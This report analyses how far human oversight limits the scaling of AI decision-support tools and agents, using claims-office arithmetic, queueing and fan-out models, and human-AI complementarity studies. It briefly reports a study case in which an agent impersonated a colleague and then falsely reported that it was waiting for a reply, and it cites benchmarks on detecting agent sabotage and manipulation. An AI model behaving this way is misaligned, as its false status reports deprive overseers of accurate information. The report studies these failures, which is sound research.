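# Limits on scaling human-AI systems built from decision-support tools and task-specific assistants

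## What are decision-support tools and task-specific assistants, and what would it mean to scale them?

A decision-support tool is a computer system that gives a person a prediction, a ranking or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. A task-specific assistant carries out one bounded kind of task on request, such as translating a letter or finishing a line of code. Banks, hospitals, insurers and software firms use AI in both ways. Both take human time because someone has to frame the request, read the output, and act on it or discard it. A firm can rent more computing power within days but can't add experienced loan officers or radiologists that quickly, so the use of these systems may grow only as fast as the number of people available to work with them.

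### Tool, assistant and agent

Agents are harder to classify, partly because the term has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents*. They compare two prominent definitions. OpenAI's emphasises the result, describing systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's emphasises the language model's control over its own process and use of software tools. For questions about human attention, it is enough to define an agent as a system that chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal without a new instruction for each one. Agents differ from tools and assistants in who chooses the steps and who commits the action, meaning who makes it take effect. In all three cases, a person normally sets the goal.

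| System | Who chooses the goal | Who chooses the steps | Who commits the action | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | Lender | Loan officer | Loan officer | Decision-support tool |
| Radiology triage | Hospital | Radiologist | Radiologist for the diagnosis, system for the queue | Decision-support tool, mostly |
| Code completion | Programmer | Programmer, with the system drafting the next lines | Programmer | Task-specific assistant |
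| Coding agent | Programmer | System | System, often with a person approving the final change | Agent |

A credit score is a clear example of decision support when a loan officer weighs it against the rest of the file. If the lender instead refuses every application below a cut-off without anyone opening the file, the score and the statistical model behind it are the same, but they no longer support a person's decision because the refusal follows automatically from a rule.

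Radiology triage is a less clear case. The system analyzes incoming images and moves suspected emergencies up the reading list. A radiologist still reads every image and signs every report, but the system reorders the list without the radiologist's approval, and patients whose scans end up at the bottom wait longer. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, argue that autonomy is a relation between a machine, a task and a situation, since almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. They also doubt that supplying options is always a subordinate role, because if the machine filters the options and the person has no other way to learn of them, it is not obvious who holds the power.

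With code completion, the programmer plans the work and accepts or rejects each suggestion with a keystroke. A coding agent starts from a description of a fault, looks for the cause, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) puts code completion on the lowest of five levels and coding agents such as Devin on the fourth. Office software has a similar range. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on AI in smaller companies, distinguishes automation that runs fixed steps, chatbots that answer questions, copilots that help inside a task, and agentic workflows that can retrieve evidence, draft a reply, open a ticket and request approval.

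One general-purpose model can fill all of these roles. Feng and colleagues show this with an example in which only the user's part changes. The user always asks the model, which can operate a computer, browse the web, run code and write documents, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT. At level 1, the user is an operator who plans the research, while the system suggests search queries, summarises a report when the user clicks a button and completes lines of code. At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The system drafts a plan, the user edits it, and the two divide the work, though the user can take over any part. At level 3, the user is a consultant. The system asks for the user's preferences and expertise, but the user cannot edit its output directly. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses this scale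 to rate agents that companies build for themselves, describes the user at the top two levels as an approver, who hears from the system only when a risky step needs approval, and an observer, who can only monitor.

These are sketches, not trials, but they show that the demand for human attention can vary enormously while the model stays the same. Much of the limit, though not all of it, therefore comes from how the system is set up. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools that agents can call, treats autonomy as a matter of how people configure the system, but it ties the ability to pursue complex goals over long periods to the underlying model and its memory. A weak model at level 4 will be autonomous but bad at the job, unless the job is simple. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can only call a calculator and runs in the background all day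 without supervision.

### From advice to action

The idea that machines should prepare decisions and people should make them is older than most of the technology. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, recorded how he spent his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) reports that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He could spend several hours calculating before a few seconds of insight. He proposed that computers take over this routine work while people set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with the very improbable situations that no program covers. Even if machines had taken over all of the 85 per cent, the remaining 15 per cent would have limited the gain to a little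 under sevenfold. Licklider studied only himself, though he said he feared that he was typical. He also expected the partnership to be an interim arrangement, which might last 10 years or 500, before machines surpassed the brain at most of its work.

Licklider mentions that SAGE, the American air-defence system, already suggested courses of action to its operators. Expert systems, which applied rules collected from specialists, followed in the 1970s and 1980s. MYCIN, developed at Stanford, recommended antibiotics for serious infections and left the prescription to the physician. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) counts expert systems among the early, constrained forms of delegation, since their builders encoded a specialised skill in software so that it could settle routine questions.

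The best-known scale of machine independence came from underwater robots. In Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank started from the fact that nobody could yet build a fully autonomous robot for such work. They proposed supervisory control, in which a person allocates tasks to a machine and then monitors it, and they laid out the possible divisions of labour as ten levels of automation. In the condensed form that most later writers use, the levels run as follows:

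1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts and reports only if the person asks.
9. It acts and reports only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

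Levels 2 to 4 describe decision support. The most important change for human workload comes between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, nothing happens until a person has given the case some attention, whereas from level 6 onwards the system can proceed even if that person is busy or asleep.

Johnson and colleagues point out two features of the original table that the short list omits. The title limited the table to "a single elemental decisive step", so level 10 never meant a machine that runs a whole operation alone. The table also listed human functions beside computer functions, with only the human able to request and only the computer able to report. Supervisory control soon became known for creating unusual jobs. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that fifteen years of automation had created more and more jobs with very high responsibility and very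 little to do.

Software companies revived the older, closer partnership in the 2020s under the name "copilot". *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, describes a co-pilot who has real skills, can watch for trouble and can take over tasks when needed, while the pilot makes the critical decisions and assigns or withdraws the co-pilot's duties. Products have since moved beyond this arrangement. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that have a persistent workspace of files, browsers and permissions, and that are judged by whether the task has reached its intended end state. People still disagree about whether some AI should remain a tool.

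### What people supply, and how much of it

People steer all these systems through human feedback, a term that covers three activities with quite different costs.

Working with an assistant starts with instructions. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Weiss (2026) describes how an expert whose knowledge is partly tacit writes a prompt, notices where the answer differs from what she wanted, and revises the prompt. This process takes longer than it sounds, and people are often unsure how to do it. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misjudged when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to send a prompt because they could not tell how far the agent would go.

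Review happens during use, when a person examines an output or action, before or after it takes effect, and approves or corrects it. Axios's *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) describes Operator, an OpenAI agent that booked tables and bought tickets but returned control to the user for passwords and payment details. This kind of escalation, where the system passes a case or decision to a person, reduces the review needed elsewhere only if the system does it at the right moments. Weiss advises checking at least a sample of the output even for well-understood tasks that a person has handed over completely.

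During training, people rate a model's answers and the developer uses the ratings to adjust the model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The adjusted model may serve millions of requests, so little rating work is needed per request. A review covers only one output, so a growing office will usually run short of reviewers long before the developer runs short of raters. For difficult work, though, the developer may struggle to find raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one.

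Feedback capacity is the amount of sound human feedback available in a given time. People's hours, attention and ability to judge all limit it. Someone who approves everything within two seconds adds very little to it, however many approvals they give.

In a hypothetical insurance office, a claims officer works 480 minutes a day and spends 12 minutes on each claim, so she settles 40 claims a day. Of the 12 minutes, 6 go on analysis (finding the policy, comparing the invoice with the cover, and working out the sum) and 6 on reading the file and deciding. Her employer then installs a decision-support tool that takes over the analysis. If using the tool takes none of her time, she needs 6 minutes per claim and can settle 80 a day. A tool that ran a hundred times faster would not raise that number, because her own 6 minutes do not depend on its speed. The figure of 80 depends on three assumptions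 that are open to doubt: that she does not redo the analysis, that the tool's reports take no longer to read than her own notes did, and that her decisions stay as good as they were.

### More cases, harder cases, wider authority

"Scaling" this office could mean processing more claims of the same kind, say 800 a day. It could also mean taking on harder claims, such as disputed injuries or suspected fraud, where 6 minutes may not be enough to judge whether the analysis is right. Or the employer could give the system more authority by letting it pay small claims that the officer never sees.

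People often confuse the last two. Johnson and colleagues distinguish two everyday senses of autonomy, self-sufficiency (the ability to manage without outside help) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). A better model is more self-sufficient and can take on harder claims, but the employer decides how self-directed it may be. Autonomy in this second sense, the range of decisions a system may take without a person's approval, can stay narrow however able the system becomes. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) bases a governance scheme on this distinction, with one scale for what an agent can do and another for what it may do. Capability informs the permission but doesn't determine it. Among the task characteristics that Tomašev and colleagues list, complexity and the cost of checking an answer matter mainly for harder cases. Reversibility matters for authority, because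 an officer can delete a bad draft letter but would find it harder to get money back from a claimant.

Of the three, only wider authority lets the system decide some claims without taking any of the officer's time. It is also the only one that stops her from using her judgement to correct the system's mistakes on those claims.

The case for a limit on scaling rests on three claims, each of which could be wrong independently of the others. One is that feedback capacity sets the ceiling, which here means the officer's 480 minutes rather than the quality or price of the model. Organisations have long faced a similar limit in the span of control, the number of workers one supervisor can direct adequately. The claim about feedback capacity would be wrong for any field in which automatic checks or AI reviewers could replace most of her reading without letting more bad decisions through.

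Another concerns delegation, or handing over a task together with some authority over how to do it. Tomašev and colleagues call it "usually a one-way request" and describe the division of work in present multi-agent systems as hard-coded and highly constrained. In the claims office, delegation would be rigid because the tool would analyse every file in the same way, regardless of its contents. It would also be one-directional because the tool could neither query an illegible invoice nor hand the claim back. If both defects are only habits of design, better design can remove them.

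The remaining argument is that success on a narrow task does not carry over to broad autonomy. Suppose the tool gets the sum right on 99 of every 100 windscreen claims. That is good evidence about how it handles those sums, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if it also chose which claims to investigate, wrote to the claimants and released the money, because those tasks require judgements that were not tested.

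## How much AI work can one person direct and check?

The officer in the claims office has 480 minutes a day and, without a tool, needs 12 for each claim, half of them for the analysis. How many claims she could handle with AI depends above all on how often the system requires her attention. Simple models from computing, economics and queueing theory give figures from 80 to 8,000 claims a day because they make different assumptions about which work reaches her. A fourth model, from robotics, covers agents that run for a long time between checks. All four assume she works equally well every minute, which is optimistic because attention fades during long runs of routine checking.

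### When she decides every claim

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share between them. The rest takes as long as before and soon accounts for most of the running time. Amdahl's law applies equally well to work that a person shares with a machine. If p is the share of the original time that the machine takes over, s the factor by which it speeds up that share, and S the speed-up of the whole job, then

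S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the claims office, p is one half. Suppose the officer has to wait while the tool runs. If the tool does the analysis ten times faster than she did, the analysis takes 0.6 minutes and she settles about 73 claims a day instead of 40. If it is a hundred times faster, she settles about 79. However large s becomes, S stays below 1/(1 − p), which is 2 here, so she will always settle fewer than 80 claims a day.

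This result depends on her spending 6 minutes on every claim. A better tool could reduce that time, for example by showing the disputed clause beside the matching line of the invoice. If it cut her time to 3 minutes, she could settle up to 160 claims a day. But she may also have to check the tool's work. If she spent 3 minutes checking its sums on top of her own 6, she would settle 53 claims a day and lose two-thirds of the gain.

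*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 software developers and found that 83 per cent thought coding agents reduced their workload, while 59 per cent found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. Half of the developers said that agents lightened their workload but also found five or more kinds of supervision work highly demanding. The survey collected opinions and did not time the work, so it doesn't show how much of the saving is left after checking.

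Coding agents already write code much faster than people can read it. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. A programmer who reads every line therefore gets at most 40 lines a minute from any agent, however fast it writes.

### When the system refers only some claims

The ceiling of 80 disappears if some claims never reach the officer. Luis Garicano proposed a model of this arrangement in 2000 to explain why firms have layers of management. As *Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* describes it, workers solve the problems they can and take the rest to their managers, who spend their time talking to the workers and understanding the problems. The managers solve some of these and pass the rest to the next layer, which reserves the experts' time for cases that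 need it.

Let h be the time the helper spends on each referred case, as a fraction of her working day, and q the share of all cases that the workers refer to her. If n cases arrive in a day, helping takes up n·h·q of her day. She has no time left when this reaches 1, so the largest number of cases she can cover is

n = 1 / (h·q)

In Garicano's model, each worker handles one case per period, so n, the number of cases per manager, is also the number of workers a manager can supervise. With software, it is easier to count cases than workers, because one program can process as many cases as the computers allow.

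If the officer needs 6 minutes for each referred claim, h is 6/480, or 0.0125. A system that refers one claim in ten (q = 0.1) lets her cover 800 claims a day, and one that refers one in a hundred lets her cover 8,000. She reads 80 files a day in both cases. Halving h would help as much as halving q, but q can be reduced much further. Referrals can fall a hundredfold, but the same cut in h would leave her about four seconds per claim, which is too little time to understand a disputed injury claim.

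Adding a layer extends the arrangement. Suppose ten officers each cover 800 claims a day, and each solves nine-tenths of the 80 referrals she receives. Each passes the other 8 to a specialist, who receives 80 in total and, at 6 minutes each, is also fully occupied. These eleven people cover 8,000 claims a day. The office would need a hundred officers if every claim took 6 minutes of someone's time. The economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs have since added AI to this framework.

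These numbers fall sharply if the officer also has to look at every claim. If each check takes c minutes, she can cover 480/(c + 6q) claims a day. A one-minute check reduces the figure from 800 to 300 at q = 0.1, and from 8,000 to 453 at q = 0.01. Even if the system referred no claims, she could cover at most 480 a day with a one-minute check. Amdahl's law applies again, because every claim takes a fixed amount of her time.

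If she checks only a sample, spending a minute on one claim in ten, she can cover about 690 claims at q = 0.1 and 3,000 at q = 0.01. But she would see only about a tenth of the errors, so the sample is better for estimating the system's error rate than for correcting its mistakes. How much checking is worthwhile depends on the work. Tomašev and colleagues point out that critical tasks may justify highly accurate and expensive oversight, while routine ones can do with less.

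Automatic checks can also shorten c. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who run other agents and fixed scripts on a change before reading it themselves. One developer reported reviewing only what had "already been checked for obvious mistakes". How much a person can then shorten the final check depends on what the automatic checks miss, and a person would have found obvious mistakes quickly anyway.

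### Known and unknown failures

Garicano's formula makes the strong assumption that the system either settles a claim correctly or refers it. A worker who can't solve a problem knows it and asks for help, but software may not. In a known failure, the system stops and refers the case, or a check catches the error, so a person can step in. In an unknown failure, the system produces a wrong result that looks like a success, such as paying the wrong sum, and goes on to the next claim. The formula counts known failures towards q because they take up the officer's time, but it omits unknown failures, which take none.

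A low referral rate can therefore be a bad sign. Suppose the system handles 800 claims a day, refers 80 to the officer and gets 2 per cent of the other 720 wrong, which makes about 14 wrong decisions a day. The employer then changes the threshold so that the same model refers only one claim in a hundred, and gives it 8,000 claims a day. The system now settles 720 claims a day that it would previously have referred. If it gets half of those wrong, and still 2 per cent of the easier 7,200, it makes about 500 wrong decisions a day. The officer still receives 80 claims a day, but her span has increased tenfold and the number of errors about thirty-five-fold.

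It is hard to establish how often agents miss their own failures, but failed runs provide some evidence. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, and in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a deviation in only 31 per cent of all runs, and no response removed the error.

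In their opening example, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply, so anyone glancing at its status would have seen nothing wrong.

The study covers only failed runs, so it does not show what share of all results are unknown failures, and a language model annotated them. Even so, if fewer than a third of failures raise any flag, a calculation based on referrals alone will overstate how much work a person can safely cover. Wang and colleagues estimate that independent judges could have caught most of these errors by reading the evidence that the agents ignored. Such judges would turn unknown failures into known ones. This would improve the decisions but raise q and so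 reduce the span, unless the judges could also correct the errors.

### When referrals arrive at random

The figure of 800 claims also leaves the officer no spare time. Its 80 referrals, at 6 minutes each, fill her 480 minutes exactly. This works if a referral arrives every 6 minutes and takes exactly 6 minutes to settle, but in practice referrals come in bunches and some take much longer than others.

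The simplest model of this is the M/M/1 queue. The two Ms stand for "memoryless", meaning that cases arrive at random moments and that the time each one takes also varies at random, with many short cases and a few long ones. The 1 means that one person deals with them. If λ is the average number of cases arriving in a day and μ the average number she can handle, the mean time from a case's arrival to its completion is

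W = 1 / (μ − λ)

For the officer, μ is 80.

| Cases reaching her per day | Share of her time in use | Mean time from arrival to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 56 | 70% | 20 minutes |
| 72 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 79 | 99% | 8 hours (one working day) |
| 80 or more | 100% | No steady state |

Going from 72 cases to 79 adds a tenth to her work and makes the wait eight times as long. At 80 or more, the average delay keeps growing for as long as the office runs. Random variation causes these delays. If arrivals and handling times were perfectly regular, nobody would wait unless the number passed 80.

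A sensible employer would therefore plan for fewer than 800 claims a day. To keep the mean delay to an hour, the system could refer 72 cases a day, which means 720 claims at q = 0.1. There is also a case for a lower limit. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones), by Cummings and Mitchell (2008), cites several studies that found operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. The officer would reach that level at 56 referrals a day, or 560 claims.

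Whether an hour's delay matters depends on what happens during it. *SARC* (2026), a proposed governance framework for agents, compares the waiting time with the period in which someone can still undo the action cheaply. It uses a version of the queue with several operators, in which a case waits on average

W<sub>q</sub> = P / (cμ − λ)

before anyone looks at it. Here c is the number of operators and P the probability that a new case finds them all busy. With one officer and 72 cases a day, the wait is 54 minutes, to which the decision itself adds 6. Two officers who share a queue of 144 cases are just as busy, yet the average wait falls to about 26 minutes because a case goes to whichever of them is free first. If the bank allows 35 minutes to recall a payment, the single officer's average decision, after 60 minutes, comes too late, while the pair's, after about 32, comes just in time (though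 many individual ones would not).

When the wait is too long, *SARC* gives the employer four options: add operators, refer fewer kinds of case, block that kind of action outright, or treat the action as denied if nobody answers in time. Each option creates a problem elsewhere. For instance, denial by default protects the insurer from wrong payments, but claimants with good claims have to wait or appeal. The calculation also means that an employer has to decide how many people will answer referrals when it chooses a referral rule. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines failures that include oversight becoming overloaded faster than people can intervene.

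Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that with agents, oversight becomes a matter of allocating attention rather than issuing commands. Taking the most urgent referrals first would get more of them to the officer in time, but the others would wait longer, and she would have no more time overall.

### When agents run unattended between checks

Claims are short and separate, but a robot or a coding agent may work for much longer and need a person only now and then. A more natural question for these systems is how many of them one person can keep running. Robotics researchers call this number fan-out. It depends on neglect time (NT), how long a robot can run without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time (IT), how long a person needs to get it back on course.

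Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. They use "interaction effort", IE, for the person's part, so the share is IE/(IE + NT), and fan-out is its inverse, (IE + NT)/IE. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, write the same relation as

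fan-out = NT/IT + 1

An agent that runs for 45 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention has a fan-out of 10, because the person can attend to nine other agents for 5 minutes each while it runs.

Crandall and colleagues present this as an upper bound for identical, independent robots. In a mixed team, each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the person to attend to all the others, so one robot with a short neglect time can limit the size of the whole team. If one agent can run unattended for only 10 minutes and every agent needs 5 minutes of attention, the person has time for two others and the team cannot exceed three, even if those two could each run for 45 minutes.

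*Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, gives another version, which divides activity time by interaction time. Activity time is NT + O·IT, where O is the share of the interaction during which the robot stays active. The result is NT/IT + O, so the "plus one" holds only if the robot keeps working throughout the interaction. A car does this, since it moves while the driver steers, but a coding agent that stops and waits for review has an O close to zero. The answer for the 45-minute agent is then 9 instead of 10.

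Making robots faster can reduce the number that one person can direct. Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race to find ten targets in simulated mazes, with 18 robots available to each person. When they tripled the speed of the simplest robots, which stop at the first obstacle, the robots got stuck sooner. Fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, which means a person could no longer keep even one robot moving all the time.

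A higher fan-out means more agents, but not necessarily more finished work. If the 45-minute agent did the same job in 15 minutes, its fan-out would drop from 10 to 4, but the person would still finish one job every 5 minutes, or 96 in a 480-minute day. Longer runs raise output per person only if the work done per run grows faster than the time needed to review it. If a 90-minute run produces twice as much code and takes 10 minutes to review, output per person stays the same. Olsen and Goodrich similarly note that a robot that accepted its orders in formal logic might run unattended for a long time, but writing the orders could take more effort than the extra running time saves.

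Smarter robots raised fan-out in the races, but the density of obstacles also mattered. In mazes where obstacles filled 35 per cent of the space, people kept an average of 1.46 of the simplest robots active, 2.94 of those that could bounce off obstacles, and 5.11 of those that could plan a path around what they sensed. With 22 per cent obstacles, the average for the planning robots was 9.09. These robots never crashed or broke down, so the averages are probably higher than they would be with less reliable robots.

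### Waiting, and what people have managed in practice

Even the upper bound of 10 assumes that the person goes to each agent the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting time, WT, to the denominator:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If the 45-minute agent typically waits 4 minutes before the person turns to it, its fan-out falls to 6. The person may be busy with another agent, as in the queueing model, or may not have noticed that anything is wrong.

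Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones for two 30-minute sessions to find out which kind of waiting matters more. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Putting the waits measured in the harder session into the formula reduced the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on which of four levels of automation the person had.

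The reduction was still 36 per cent at the highest level, where the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. A version in which the computer recommended schedule changes seems to have backfired. People became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. These differences are tentative because only three people were tested at each level, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying the results to other fields. They also always used four drones, so the reduction is a prediction from the formula rather than a measurement of how many drones people could control. Estimates from earlier simulations that they cite range from 1 to 12 aircraft.

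People's behaviour accounts for part of this variation. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck, and found that this overestimated how long users left the robots alone. Users stepped in earlier because they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, measures what the robot can do separately from how the person distributes attention. Across three experiments, this model predicted fan-out more accurately than older models, which overestimated it. Perkins also found that commanding robots in groups allows larger teams, but the person loses the ability to see and direct individual robots.

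Evidence on how many software agents one person can oversee is newer and thinner. Tomašev and colleagues treat it as an open question how many an expert can oversee reliably, without too much fatigue or too many errors. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers at their own organisation who regularly ran several coding sessions at once. Eight of them usually ran three. Their maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one person who could hand small, isolated problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. One developer who ran five or six said he was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect". These people were experienced enthusiasts, and the figures count every session they ran, whether or not they checked it properly.

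Long and colleagues then built a tool to help with supervision. It plans which tasks can run side by side, keeps a log of each session and shows which agents are waiting for input. In an experiment, 16 developers did matched sets of short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63 per cent higher rate and supervised, on average, one more agent at the busiest moment. They also spent less effort keeping track of sessions and switching between them. Their sense of control and of whether their interventions had succeeded did not improve significantly. A modest improvement could easily go undetected with only 16 people, but the pattern makes sense because a dashboard can show that an agent has finished without making its code quicker to check.

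## Does a person who decides with AI advice decide better?

People with AI advice usually decide better than people without it, but in experiments they often do no better than the software alone. This second comparison matters to an employer who could let the software decide without a person. The number of claims an officer can check in a day doesn't show whether her checking improves the decisions.

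Researchers use the word complementarity for the result they hope for, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it in terms of error. If L<sub>H</sub>, L<sub>AI</sub> and L<sub>HAI</sub> are the errors of the person, the AI and the pair on the same cases, complementarity requires that

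L<sub>HAI</sub> < min(L<sub>H</sub>, L<sub>AI</sub>)

To improve on the person, the person and tool together only need a lower loss than the person alone (L<sub>HAI</sub> below L<sub>H</sub>). Suppose a claims officer alone gets 80 of 100 insurance claims right, the tool alone gets 90, and the two together get 86. The tool has helped her, but the insurer would have made four more correct decisions by using the tool alone. Improving on the person is still a sensible standard where the law or the employer requires a person to decide.

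### What overrides add and what they spoil

Suppose the officer must approve or refuse each of 100 claims, and the tool's recommendation is right for 90 of them. She overrides 10 recommendations. Because there are only two possible answers, an override is right exactly when the tool was wrong. If six of her overrides correct errors and four introduce errors, the officer and the tool together decide 90 + 6 − 4 = 92 claims correctly. If three correct errors and seven introduce them, the total is 86. If she had picked the 10 claims at random, she would on average have corrected one error and introduced nine, for a total of 82.

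More than half of her overrides must therefore hit errors, although only a tenth of the recommendations are wrong. Let e be the tool's error rate, t the share of its wrong answers that she overrides, and f the share of its right answers that she overrides. Then

accuracy of the pair = (1 − e) + e·t − (1 − e)·f

and she improves on the tool only if t/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. If the tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time, she has to be more than 9 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. If it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely.

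In the example with 92 correct decisions, she overrides 6 of the 10 wrong answers and 4 of the 90 right ones, so she is 13.5 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. The table shows what happens if the insurer buys better tools and her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stays the same.

| Accuracy of the tool | Errors she corrects per 1,000 claims | Right answers she spoils per 1,000 claims | Accuracy of the pair |
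|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 40 | 92.0% |
| 95% | 30 | 42 | 93.8% |
| 99% | 6 | 44 | 95.2% |

A person using an AI tool makes better decisions as the tool improves, but is less accurate than the tool alone once the tool is right more than about 93 per cent of the time. The person might learn to override a better tool less often, and so change fewer right answers to wrong ones. But the tool's remaining errors may be ones that would fool the person too.

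The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If wrongly refusing a disability claim does far more harm than wrongly paying for a windscreen, the person deciding could correct one such refusal, change several right answers on windscreens to wrong ones, and still do more good than harm. Her task gets harder when there are more than two possible answers, because she can spot an error and replace it with another.

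### The average result

The best-known evidence on complementarity is the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which pools the results of earlier studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched 5,126 papers and found 74 that met their criteria. These contained 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed 370 results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

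The effect of combining people with AI depended on which did better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One experiment used the same design for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That judgement would matter a great deal, since people made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems.

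Tasks that involved choosing between fixed options showed losses (g = −0.27), while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed gains (g = 0.19). The gains came from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. It may exist because creative work contains routine parts that a person can leave to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then picked an answer.

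*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that these experiments predate frontier language models and mostly concern classifiers, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022–23 alone showed no overall effect. However, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the meta-analysis, finds the same pattern in a much larger set of results. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The margin of error is too wide to say that the shortfall has grown.

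Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update include a measurement of the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether people improve on what the AI does alone. Results also vary so much between studies that the average predicts the result in any particular office poorly.

The experiments may also underestimate how well people decide with AI advice once they have had time to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that most experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their decisions were right. Experiments that gave this feedback showed somewhat better results, though the evidence is tentative. A claims officer who hears which of her decisions were reversed on appeal might learn when to overrule the tool.

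### Choosing between two answers

If a person and an AI answer the same question separately, a simple rule could choose the answer more likely to be right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested such rules in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 1,886 questions from nine existing datasets. About 420 people recruited online, who were not experts in the subjects, answered the questions and rated their confidence. The language model GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and its most frequent answer counted as its response. Xu and colleagues left out one dataset because the model answered 98.3 per cent of its questions correctly.

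The researchers used 40 per cent of the remaining questions to convert stated confidence into realistic probabilities and to set the thresholds for each group of datasets. They then tested the rules on the other 952 questions. One of the two best rules took the human participants' majority answer if their confidence was above one threshold and the model's was below another, and otherwise took the model's answer.

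| Dataset | Task | People | AI | Best two-threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Factual questions | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long stories | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench | Reasoning puzzles | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Specialist questions | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
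| Hidden Agenda | Spotting an AI tutor that manipulates the user | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | Spotting sabotage by an agent | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies | Spotting an assistant that defends false answers | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| All | | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The gain of 0.4 percentage points amounts to about four questions, which could easily be chance. A perfect rule would have scored about 78 per cent, because people were right and the model was wrong on 8.9 per cent of questions. The rules couldn't identify these questions because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. In the three datasets about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. If a system referred claims on the basis of its own confidence, the errors it made confidently would never reach the officer.

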